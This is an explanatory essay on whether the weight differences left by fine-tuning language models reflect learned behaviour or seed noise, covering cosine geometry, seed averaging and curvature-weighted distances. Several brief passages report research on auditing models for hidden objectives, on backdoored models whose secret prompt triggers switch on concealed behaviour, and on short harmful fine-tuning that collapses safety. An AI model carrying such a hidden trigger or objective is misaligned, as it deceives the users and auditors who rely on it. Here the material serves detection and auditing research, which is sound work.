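# When weight differences between fine-tuned models carry meaning and when they are noise

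## Weight differences and three ways they can carry meaning

A weight difference is a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns) after further training minus its weights before, entry by entry. Researchers compute it to find out what the training did, to trace a behaviour to the data that caused it, or to move a behaviour into or out of a model by arithmetic. These uses all assume that the difference reflects what the model learned. Part of it does, but another part depends on chance features of the training run, such as the order of the examples, and would differ in a second run.

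A language model turns a text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) through a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those multiplications. Most of them are in large matrices, and a small model has a few hundred million weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its training examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, takes a small batch of examples, works out which way each weight should move to lower the loss on that batch, moves all of them slightly, and goes on to the next batch.

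Pretraining starts from random weights and runs this procedure over an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning takes existing weights and continues on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions or writing in a house style. The model that a fine-tuning run starts from is its base model, even if that model is already a finished chat assistant. With θ_base for the full list of weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the list afterwards, the weight difference is

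Δ = θ_ft − θ_base

Δ is also called a delta, an update or a "weight diff". In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called it a task vector because they added it to a model's weights θ to get θ + λΔ, where λ sets the strength of the edit. Adding Δ to the base model at λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model exactly, so the subtraction loses no information and filters out no noise.

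The recipe for a fine-tuning run consists of the choices the experimenter makes: the data, the loss, the optimizer, the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and the number of steps. A random number generator, started from a number called the seed, determines the rest. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, list what changes with a new seed: the starting values of any newly added weights, the order of the training data and, if the recipe draws examples from a larger pool, which examples are used for training. They describe a checkpoint (one saved set of weights) as one sample from its recipe. A weight difference is also one sample, because it is a checkpoint minus a fixed base model.

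### Size and direction

The usual measure of the size of a weight difference is the Frobenius norm. Square every entry of the matrix, add up the squares and take the root:

‖Δ‖ = √(Σ Δᵢⱼ²)

The Frobenius norm of a weight difference is the length of the vector formed by writing all the matrix's entries in one row. The same formula covers a whole model if the row includes the entries of all its matrices. The squared norm is often called the energy. A norm means little by itself, so researchers tend to state it relative to the norm of the weights. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared seven pairs of released base and instruction-tuned models and found updates between 1% and 13% of the size of the weights.

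Two weight changes of equal size can have very different effects. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, solves 59.5% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Altaf added random noise to each of its matrices, as large as the change that the developers' post-training had made to that matrix, and accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%. The released assistant, which has the developers' changes instead of the noise, scores 64.5%.

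Direction therefore needs its own measure, and the standard one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two weight differences:

cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) = ⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. For the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), the numerator is 2 + 2 = 4 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Doubling either vector does not change the cosine.

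### What a small cosine means in a billion dimensions

Two arrows drawn at random in a plane can easily point in nearly the same direction, but in a space with many dimensions this practically never happens. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives this as follows.

We can choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, because a random direction favours no axis. If both vectors have length 1, their cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, with positive and negative values equally likely.

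For two random vectors with 384 entries, the typical size of the cosine is about 0.051, which *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses as its chance level. For a billion entries it is about 0.00003, so a cosine of 0.05 is near the chance level for 384 entries but about 1,600 times the chance level for a billion. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved that the angle between two random vectors with d entries differs from 90° by ε or more with probability at most K√d (cos ε)^(d−2), where K is a constant. This bound falls rapidly as d grows. When d is a billion and ε corresponds to a cosine of 0.05, the factor (cos ε)^(d−2) is less than 10^(−500,000).

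Chance can't explain this cosine of 0.05, but someone who knows one vector still knows almost nothing about the other. The angle between them is about 87°. The best approximation of one vector by rescaling the other captures 0.05², or 0.25%, of the first vector's squared length, and subtracting that approximation leaves 99.9% of its length.

Comparison with random directions is also a weak test. Two fine-tuning runs from one base model may share a text format, an optimizer and some training examples, and any of these could push their cosine above the chance level. Altaf compared runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. Two runs trained the model to prefer the better of two answers, with different seeds and only 16% of their answer pairs in common. Their weight differences had a cosine of 0.084. A control run used the same pairs as the first run but swapped "better" and "worse"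 in a random half of them, so that there was no net preference to learn. It picked the better answer in 51% of held-out pairs, against 65% and 74% for the real runs. Its cosine was still 0.040 with the first real run and 0.001 with the second. The two real runs had the highest cosine, but the control had all its pairs in common with the first run, half of them with the same labels, so some of these cosines may come from shared examples. Altaf does not treat them as a measure of the preference alone, which seems right for one control run on one model.

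### Reproducible, specific, causal

Someone who says that a weight difference "encodes" a behaviour may be making any of three claims:

- The difference is *reproducible*: it recurs when the recipe runs again with a new seed.
- The difference is *specific*: other training does not produce it.
- The difference is *causal*: adding it to a model, or removing it, changes the behaviour.

Each claim must be about a stated feature of the weight difference, such as the whole vector, its strongest direction in one matrix, or only the layers where it is largest. One feature can recur across runs even when another does not.

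The test for reproducibility is to run the recipe again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is before claiming that two objects differ in length. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on examples of function calling and compared the models through their activations, the intermediate values a network computes on an input. They recorded which internal features were active together and kept the 10,000 strongest links. On a scale from 0 (identical sets of links) to 1 (no links in common), the fine-tuned models lay 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model, and runs that differed only in the seed lay 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. The effect of training clearly exceeds the spread between seeds, but the spread is more than half as large as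 the effect. The same kind of comparison applies to weights, though these particular numbers do not, because they are distances between activations.

Testing specificity requires a different comparison, with a placebo fine-tune that matches the real run in everything except the content under study. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. One of their methods searches the weight difference for words that the model has learned to respond to, and in several models it ranked the trigger first or second. The trigger ranked just as high in controls trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The method had therefore found a word that was in the fine-tuning data, but the ranking did not show whether that word switched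 on a hidden behaviour. A comparison with the base model alone could not have settled that question.

A causal claim requires an intervention. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting weight difference from the original model. This cut its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while subtracting a random vector of equal size changed nothing. The random vector is a necessary control because an edit that damages a model enough will remove almost any behaviour. Altaf's noise, which ruined a model's arithmetic, would also have removed many other behaviours without targeting them.

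A weight difference can be reproducible without being specific to the trained behavior or causing it. Suppose a team fine-tunes a chat model to slip praise for a certain brand of tea into its answers. They run the recipe ten times, and each time the largest change in one middle layer points in nearly the same direction. A colleague then fine-tunes the same base model on the same questions, with answers of the same length and layout that never mention tea, and gets that direction again, so it is not specific to tea. When the team removes the direction from the ten tea models, the models praise the tea as often as before, so it does not cause the praise either. The direction probably has to do with the layout of the answers.

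Other combinations occur in practice. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), low-rank adapters (a compact form of fine-tuning) from two seeds changed the models' predictions in nearly the same way (correlation 0.934), although their weight differences had almost unrelated directions (cosine 0.026). In Chen and colleagues' study, fine-tuning moved the pattern of links well beyond the spread between seeds, and further than preference training with the same number of steps did. Disabling the features whose links had moved affected the model twelve times as much, on average, as disabling a matched random set. But the prediction that this effect would be tied to the fine-tuned stage was reversed in two of three settings, and the third setting failed its own validity check. They therefore claim that the links moved, but not that the mechanism changed.

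The test for specificity can also give a false positive. The accidental part of a run's weight difference differs from what any other run produces, including reruns of the same recipe. With one real run and one placebo, this noise looks specific to the real training. Only repeating both the real run and the placebo can show that it is noise.

### Why one run is often not enough

Much work on weight differences relies on a single fine-tuning run. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes model auditing as trying to detect hidden objectives or undesirable behaviour in deployed models, and one way to do this is to compare a model with its base. Auditors often have little else to go on. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the fine-tuning data is often unpublished or too large to work through, while the weights may be public. But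 an auditor who has only the finished model cannot repeat the fine-tuning without its data. Chen and colleagues raise the same problem with research that compares a released base model with a released descendant, because each descendant comes from one run and interpreting the difference assumes that a second run would have produced similar weights.

Publishers rarely report results from more than one training run. Choi and colleagues examined 300 widely downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and found three whose documentation did so. In a random sample of 200 of these models, more than half stated the seed, usually 42, the training software's default. Knowing the seed helps someone repeat the run, but not estimate how different the model would have been with another seed.

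If a model trained on one dataset misbehaves and a model trained on another does not, attributing the misbehavior to the first dataset is risky because the seed may be the cause. Choi and colleagues trained a detector of false answers many times with the same recipe, changing only the seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, roughly one in five failed to reach the required level, and several did little better than guessing. Anyone who had also changed the data between a good run and a bad one would have found it easy to believe that the data made the difference. Weight editing carries a similar risk, since an edit that uses the weight difference from one run may depend on a part of that difference that the next run will not contain.

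Tests of auditing methods face the same problem. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied models with planted quirks, which researchers use to test auditing methods. How easily the methods found a quirk depended strongly on how the model had been trained, even among models that showed the quirk about equally often. Some of the difference between training methods could be noise from individual runs, so they also trained one family of models with three orderings of the data.

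## Separating what training runs share from what differs between them

A researcher who has several runs of one recipe can estimate how much of a weight difference will come back in the next run. Write the weight difference from seed s as a sum:

Δ_s = μ + ε_s

The shared part μ is the weight difference averaged over all possible seeds for the recipe. The run-specific part ε_s is what remains for seed s after subtracting μ. Any set of runs can be split this way, because the split only defines two terms. Making predictions requires three assumptions: each ε_s is perpendicular to μ, the ε_s of different seeds are perpendicular to each other, and they all have the same length ‖ε‖.

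The right angles hold on average for any recipe. The run-specific parts average to zero by construction, so their inner products with μ (the numerator in the cosine formula) also average to zero, as do those between the run-specific parts of independent seeds. The inner products for single runs could still be far from zero, but they should be close to it if the noise spreads over many dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

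The cosine between two runs now follows. Multiplying out their inner product gives

⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ = ‖μ‖² + ⟨μ, ε₂⟩ + ⟨ε₁, μ⟩ + ⟨ε₁, ε₂⟩ = ‖μ‖²

because the last three terms are zero. By Pythagoras, each run has squared length ‖μ‖² + ‖ε‖². Hence

c = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖ε‖²)

The cosine c between two runs is the fraction of each run's squared length that they share. A cosine of 0.05 therefore means a shared fraction of 5%, even though either run alone captures only 0.25% of the other. A single run approximates μ poorly, with a cosine of √c, here 0.22. Predicting one run from another loses accuracy twice, because the first run only approximates μ and μ only approximates the second run.

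Averaging brings a researcher closer to μ, because run-specific parts in unrelated directions partly cancel. The sum of k perpendicular vectors of length ‖ε‖ has squared length k‖ε‖², and dividing the sum by k leaves ‖ε‖²/k. The mean of k runs then has this squared cosine with μ:

cos² = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖ε‖²/k) = kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

The right-hand side is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychology, which gives the reliability of a long test built from k equally good shorter tests. With c = 0.2, the cosine with μ is 0.45 for one run, 0.71 for the mean of four and 0.89 for the mean of sixteen. With c = 0.02, the mean of sixteen runs has a cosine of only 0.50.

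### Fifty fine-tunes of one image model

This geometry first drew attention in work on images. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They did this 50 times, changing only the seed. In each layer, the 50 weight differences had almost the same length, and the angle between any two of them was almost the same. If the lengths and angles are constant, then all runs lie at the same distance from their common centre, and the directions from that centre to each run and to the base model are at right angles to one another.

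Finding the true centre would require infinitely many runs, so Jang and colleagues used the mean of all 50 instead. That mean includes the runs being tested, which shortens the distances slightly. The expected distance for a mean of N runs is σ√(1/N − 1/50), where σ is the length of one run-specific part. The distance for single runs is 13.133, so σ is about 13.27, and the formula then gives the other expected distances.

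| Runs averaged | Expected distance from centre | Measured distance | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on five altered test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sets σ) | 13.133 | 79.72% | 46.37% |
| 2 | 9.19 | 9.192 | 80.24% | 47.76% |
| 3 | 7.43 | 7.439 | 80.35% | 48.18% |
| 5 | 5.63 | 5.633 | 80.47% | 48.53% |
| 50 | 0 | about 0 | 80.59% | 48.85% |

The match is less informative than it looks, because the formula for the squared distance holds for any 50 vectors when averaged over every way of picking N of them. It is more informative that the distance depended little on which runs were picked, with a standard deviation of 0.004 for single runs and at most 0.025 for the averages. If the runs had formed two tight clusters, the mean of two runs would sometimes have been near the centre and sometimes as far out as a single run.

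Accuracy rose with every step towards the centre, and two runs gave more than half of the gain. Jang and colleagues also sampled random weights around the centre, matching the noise in each layer to the spread between seeds. The sampled models scored about as well as the trained ones, so whether the deviation from the centre came from training or random noise hardly mattered for ImageNet accuracy.

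Smaller sets of five or ten runs gave equally steady lengths and angles with other architectures, optimizers and datasets. The final classifier and the bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its result) differed much less between seeds than the large matrices did, and the angles shrank as training went on. The shared fraction c therefore depends on the layer and the point in training. A single cosine for a whole model combines the layers' values, giving the most weight to the layers that changed most.

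The same formula, kc/(1 + (k − 1)c), gives the scaling factor that brings the mean closest to μ, so a researcher with few runs should shrink their mean towards the base model. Jang and colleagues did so layer by layer with two runs. The distance to the centre fell from 9.19 to 7.62, and accuracy on the altered test sets (such as sketches and unusual photographs) rose from 47.8% to 50.4%. The shrunken mean was also more accurate than the mean of all 50 runs, even though the 50-run mean lies much closer to the centre. On those test sets the best weights lay between the centre and the base model, so closeness to μ cannot fully explain the gain.

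### The same geometry in a language model

Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, fine-tuned Laya, a model with 421 million weights that reads a text and picks an answer from a list, such as the department that should handle a customer's complaint. Four runs used the same plain recipe with different seeds. Five other recipes each changed one thing. Four of these added examples to teach a skill, such as ignoring instructions hidden in the text, and the fifth stopped shuffling the answer options.

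Pairs of runs of one recipe had a cosine of 0.42. If the model above holds, 42% of a run's squared length is shared, a single run has a cosine of 0.65 with μ, and the mean of four runs has a cosine of 0.86 with μ. Khan and colleagues checked the assumption about the noise by measuring from one of the plain runs instead of from the base model. Relative to run 0, runs 1 and 2 are at ε₁ − ε₀ and ε₂ − ε₀. If the noise vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, these two differences have an inner product of ‖ε‖² and squared lengths of 2‖ε‖², so their cosine should be 0.5. The measured value was 0.50.

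Subtracting the same reference run from several fine-tuned models gives the resulting differences a cosine of about 0.5 with each other, even if the models have nothing else in common. When the models with added skills were measured from one plain run, their differences had an average cosine of 0.45. Without this baseline, that value might have been mistaken for a sign of a common skill.

The study did not clearly reproduce the accuracy gain from averaging. The mean of the four plain runs scored 0.3 points higher than its members, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +1.3. But averaging 50 CLIP runs gained less than one point, and 743 questions are too few to detect a gain that small. With four seeds and one base model, the study's evidence for the geometry is much stronger than its evidence on whether averaging helps.

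### Flat and stiff directions

Two runs can learn the same thing even when the cosine between their weight changes is low. Suppose a model has 100 weights and its outputs depend only on the first. In each of two runs, training raises the first weight by 1. The other 99 weights change at random with a standard deviation of 0.3, and nothing pushes them back. The two models then give identical outputs on every input. But the shared change has ‖μ‖² = 1 and the noise has an average ‖ε‖² of 99 × 0.3² = 8.91, so the expected cosine is about 1/9.91, or 0.10.

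With so few weights, the cosine for one pair of runs could easily be 0 or 0.2. If the 99 idle weights are replaced with 990,000 that take steps a hundred times smaller, ‖ε‖² is still 8.91, but the cosine for nearly every pair is within 0.003 of 0.10. The cosine can therefore be low and nearly the same from pair to pair even though the runs behave the same.

A direction in weight space is stiff if a small step along it changes the loss sharply, and flat if the step hardly changes the loss. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this near a given set of weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss along it. In large networks, most eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are very large. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) attributes this finding to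 measurements by Sagun and colleagues in 2017 and Papyan in 2019.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved three models with seven or eight billion weights along random directions in weight space and scored them on knowledge, maths, code and safety. Scores stayed the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. Along the most harmful direction they could find, a short step ruined every score. Larger models kept their scores over a greater distance, while the scores of a model with half a billion weights declined smoothly. That decline is consistent with the damage that Altaf's random noise did to a model of about the same size.

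Flatness depends on what one measures. The plateau appears in right-or-wrong scores, but the probabilities the model assigns to answers change smoothly from the start. Moving the weights in one direction can also change one behaviour sharply and barely affect another. When Chen, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful requests for ten steps and then moved along the resulting weight difference, safety collapsed quickly while maths and coding ability stayed intact.

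In real fine-tuning runs too, the distance between two models' weights can differ sharply from the difference in what the models do. In Laya, the layers that turn the encoder's result into an answer hold 6% of the weights but account for about half of the squared distance between a skilled model and the plain one. When Khan and colleagues copied only those layers into the plain model, it gained none of the four skills. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports a case from pretraining in which a small change to the data moved the final weights 44% as far as a new seed did, but produced a loss barrier only 3% as high. The loss barrier is the rise in loss along the straight line between two models. For low-rank adapters trained from different seeds, *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) found cosines of 0.14 to 0.24 between their weights, but 0.93 to 0.97 between their effects on the model's judgements.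 However, an adapter's random starting values can lower the weight cosine by themselves.

Unlike in the toy example, the run-specific parts of real weight differences usually have some effect on a model's answers. Two plain Laya runs had about the same accuracy but disagreed on 9.5% of all test decisions. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the run-specific part is harmless, and researchers have to compare the runs' answers as well.

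### Weighting distance by curvature

A better distance gives a step along a stiff direction more weight than an equal step along a flat one. Near the end of training, where the slope of the loss is about zero, a small change Δ to the weights θ changes the loss L by

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ Σ λᵢaᵢ²

Here aᵢ is how far Δ goes along the i-th eigenvector and λᵢ is the curvature there. Replacing Δ with Δ₁ − Δ₂ gives a comparison of two runs. In the toy example, only the first weight has curvature and both runs moved it equally, so the weighted distance between them is zero. Replacing every inner product in the cosine with its weighted version, such as Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂ for Δ₁ᵀΔ₂, raises the cosine from 0.10 to 1.

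However, a "squared distance" computed from the Hessian can be negative, because λᵢ is negative where the loss curves downwards. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights. The Fisher information matrix F avoids this problem. To build it, one draws an answer from the model's own predictions, takes the gradient g of the loss on that answer (the list of slopes, one per weight) and averages ggᵀ over many inputs. ΔᵀFΔ is then the average of (g·Δ)², which cannot be negative.

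F also measures something closer to behaviour. The textbook-style guide *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes an alternative to comparing two models by the distance between their weights: comparing the probabilities they give to possible answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) gives the link for a small change Δ:

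average KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

The error shrinks with the cube of ‖Δ‖. Unlike the loss, this measure ignores whether a change makes the answers better or worse.

Neither matrix fits in a computer at full size. For Laya, H would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ entries. But ΔᵀHΔ only needs the product HΔ, and two gradient computations give that product to good accuracy:

HΔ ≈ [∇L(θ + hΔ) − ∇L(θ − hΔ)] / 2h

where h is a small number and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. One more inner product with Δ finishes the job. On eight graphics processors, Granziol and Juarev needed 2.2 seconds per product for a model with 0.6 billion weights and a batch of 160 texts, and 22 seconds for one with 32 billion weights and a batch of 80. A single weighted distance is therefore affordable. Mapping the stiff directions themselves costs more, because the standard method repeats the product many times.

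A common shortcut, treating each layer's curvature as independent of the other layers, can be badly wrong. Granziol and Juarev tested it with random vectors on the smaller model, and the error was on average 94% as large as the correct result. On a fine-tuned code model with 1.3 billion weights, the error was 121% as large, and the approximate result pointed in a direction unrelated to the correct one.

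*Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) simplifies further by keeping only the diagonal of F, one number per weight, to estimate the harm from storing weights with fewer digits. This seems reasonable for rounding errors because they are nearly independent from weight to weight, so the omitted cross terms tend to cancel. The same may be true of run-specific noise. In the shared part, however, training changes many weights in a coordinated way, so the cross terms could make up much of the total.

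These formulas hold only for small changes, and they depend on the texts used to compute them. Curvature computed on encyclopedia articles is little help in finding which directions matter for refusing harmful requests. To learn only whether two models behave alike, it is simpler to run both on the relevant inputs and compare their answers. The weighted distance is worth computing when a researcher wants to know which part of a weight difference affects the answers, for example whether it is one layer, or whether it is the mean of several runs or each run's deviation from that mean.

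### What averaging leaves in

Averaging over seeds removes what differs between runs, but μ still contains everything the recipe produces each time, including changes that almost any training would make. For example, weight decay, a common setting, shrinks every weight a little at each step regardless of what the data are about, and averaging over more seeds does not remove this effect.

We can split the shared part of recipe r again, into a generic part g that other recipes also produce and a remainder m_r that is particular to r:

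Δ_r,s = g + m_r + ε_r,s

Khan and colleagues' results suggest that this split can be very lopsided. Runs of the same recipe had a cosine of 0.42, and runs of different recipes had 0.41. If the three parts are perpendicular and runs are equally long, g accounts for about 41% of the squared length and m_r for about 1%. Averaging runs then makes different recipes look more alike. Their cosine rises from 0.41 for single runs to 0.73 for means of four, and with unlimited seeds it would approach 0.41/0.42, or about 0.98. Laya is an extreme case because the recipes shared most of their training examples, but a researcher with many seeds of only one recipe could not tell how little of what the runs share is specific to that recipe.

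Some of the generic part may come from word frequency. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, code, encyclopedia text and shuffled words, and took the strongest direction of change in each layer. In several late layers of the instruction, code and shuffled-word runs, and in one layer of the encyclopedia run, this direction raised or lowered tokens roughly in line with how often they occurred in the training data. Altaf treats this only as a pattern, because it rests on four runs and many comparisons with no correction for multiple testing.

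Weight changes that training runs share can be useful. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) extracted what the weight differences from fine-tuning on three image collections had in common and added it to the base model. This raised accuracy by more than half a point on ImageNet, which was not one of the three collections. The parts unique to each collection had little effect on ImageNet accuracy.

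Subtracting the average of a second recipe cancels g, which is the reason for placebo fine-tunes, but it also adds the second recipe's noise. Khan and colleagues paired runs by seed number and subtracted the plain run from the modified one. The resulting vectors had a cosine of 0.04 across seeds for a recipe that taught the model to rely on the descriptions of options when their names were misleading. The cosine was 0.02 for the recipe without shuffling, no higher than in a control that compared vectors from the two different recipes. Khan and colleagues conclude that about 3% of such a vector is the recipe and the rest is noise, and the control suggests that even 3% may be too high. At 3%, by the formula for averages, 32 pairs of runs must be averaged to reach a cosine of 0.71 with the true difference between the recipes.

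That small fraction still appears to carry the skill. When Khan and colleagues added the vector from one pair to two other plain runs, those runs gained on average 79% of the improvement that the recipe produced.

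## Where run-to-run differences come from

The run-specific part of a weight difference comes partly from random choices in training. These include the order of the examples, the starting values of any new layer, and often dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. Even a run that repeats all of these choices can end with different weights, because the hardware does not always add numbers in the same order.

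### Why the order of the examples matters

Take two batches, A and B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the loss on each batch at the starting weights θ, and let H_A and H_B be the Hessians there. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η first moves the weights to θ − ηg_A. At this new point the gradient on batch B is no longer g_B. To first order it is g_B − ηH_B g_A, because the Hessian gives the change in the gradient for a small change in the weights. After the step on B, the weights are

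θ_AB ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

Taking B first swaps the letters:

θ_BA ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

The terms in η are the same in both, so they cancel:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

H_B g_A is the change that a step on A makes to the gradient on B, and H_A g_B is the change that a step on B makes to the gradient on A. If neither step affects the other batch's gradient, for example because the two batches depend on separate weights, the order makes no difference. The order also makes no difference if the batches have the same gradient and Hessian, because the two terms cancel.

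A model with one weight shows the size of the effect. If the loss is ½(θ − 1)² on batch A and ½(θ + 1)² on batch B, A pulls the weight towards 1 and B towards −1. Starting from 0 with η = 0.1, training on A then B takes the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.01, while B then A takes it to −0.1 and then to 0.01. The weight ends slightly closer to the later batch's target, and the gap between the two results is 0.02. With η = 0.2 the gap is 0.08, four times as large, although the first step only doubles. A higher learning rate therefore makes the order matter more relative to the distance the weight travels.

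A real run has hundreds or thousands of batches, and a new shuffle reverses the order of about half of all pairs, so many small terms accumulate. The formula covers only plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, scales each step by running averages of recent gradients, so batch order also affects the result through those averages.

### New layers, dropout and rounding

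Fine-tuning a language model to classify text usually means adding a final layer that turns the model's activations into an answer. The new layer's weights start at random values, which affect the gradients for the whole network from the first step. Low-rank adapters also introduce randomly initialized weights, but a run that updates only existing weights does not have this source of randomness.

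Dropout randomly switches off activations during training, so the gradient on a batch depends on which ones are off. Setting the dropout rate to zero removes this source of run-to-run differences.

Rounding is harder to control. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units, and the order in which it combines their results can change from one run to the next, even with the same seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation. They could switch the effect off in cuDNN, a widely used library of neural network routines, but training then ran about 15% slower.

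### The sources do not add up

Several experiments have varied two sources of randomness separately and together. The combined spread in model scores is well below √(a² + b²), where a and b are the standard deviations from varying each source alone. The spread would equal √(a² + b²) if the sources were independent and each shifted the score by its own amount, because their variances would then add.

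In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 340 million weights, on four tasks with two possible answers each. One seed set the starting values of the new final layer, which had 2,048 weights (0.0006% of the total), and another set the order of the data. They ran all 625 combinations of 25 seeds of each kind on each of three small datasets, and all 225 combinations of 15 on a larger one. To isolate the effect of data order, they computed the standard deviation among runs with the same starting values, then averaged over the starting values. To isolate the effect of starting values, they computed it among runs with the same data order, then averaged over the orders.

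Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for pretraining in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. For each condition, they trained five models with 300 million weights each, on hardware that gives bit-for-bit repeatable results, so rounding did not add to the differences between runs.

| Experiment | Only order varies | Only starting values vary | Both vary | √(a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
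| BERT, same meaning or not | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| BERT, does one sentence imply another | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.094 |
| BERT, grammatical or not | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.131 |
| BERT, positive or negative (larger dataset) | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 0.0028 | 0.0037 |
| Pretraining loss, Kim and colleagues | 0.0072 | 0.0076 | 0.0082 | 0.0105 |

In every row, one source alone produces most of the spread. The pretraining row is weak evidence by itself, because a standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the measured 0.0082 is compatible with 0.0105. Each BERT row uses hundreds of runs. But on the three small datasets, some runs failed to learn the task and scored about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer, so those standard deviations partly reflect how often runs fail. On the larger dataset, the spread is more than twenty times smaller,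 but one source alone still produces most of it.

Summers and Dinneen tested more sources by training a small image classifier 100 times for each one on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. Accuracy averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points when only the starting values varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for random cropping and flipping of the images, and 0.22 for rounding. When everything varied at once, the standard deviation was 0.26, although independent effects would have combined to about 0.47. Whatever the source, two models disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images. In a small language model, dropout and another random operation together also produced as much spread as new starting values.

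It makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the noise to one source. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compares 50 runs of an image classifier that shared a seed with 50 that used different seeds. The same-seed runs differed only through rounding, but their standard deviation was 74% of the other group's in accuracy and 87% in loss. The paper concludes that rounding matters much more than the other sources of randomness. However, the ratios show only that rounding is enough to produce most of the spread, and shuffling the data might also have been enough.

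### How a tiny difference grows

To explain why such different sources have the same effect, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce the usual spread. They changed one weight in the first layer by a single bit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else the same. The first pair of models differed in accuracy by 10.4 points after three passes through the data, though both ended near 90%. Over 100 runs with a random bit change, the standard deviation of the final accuracy was 0.21 points, and pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of images. Giving the entire network new starting values had hardly more effect.

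The mechanism involves the curvature of the loss. Suppose two runs see the same batches and their weights differ by a small gap δ. Their gradients then differ by about Hδ, so after one step of gradient descent the gap is

δ_new ≈ δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ

where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector of H with curvature λ, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηλ. The gap shrinks if ηλ lies between 0 and 2, and it persists if the curvature is zero. It grows where the loss curves downwards (negative λ) or so sharply upwards that the step overshoots (ηλ above 2).

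A linear classifier's loss is convex, so with a suitable learning rate the gap between two runs' weights cannot grow. In Summers and Dinneen's linear models, a one-bit change altered no test predictions. Adding a single hidden layer made the spread in loss across runs more than 10,000 times as large.

The formula describes only the early growth. It predicts exponential growth where a multiplier stays above 1, but *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that the distance between disturbed and undisturbed runs does not grow exponentially over training. A limit on this distance would also explain why the effects of separate sources of randomness do not simply add together. Once two runs are about as far apart as runs of that recipe usually get, more randomness adds little distance.

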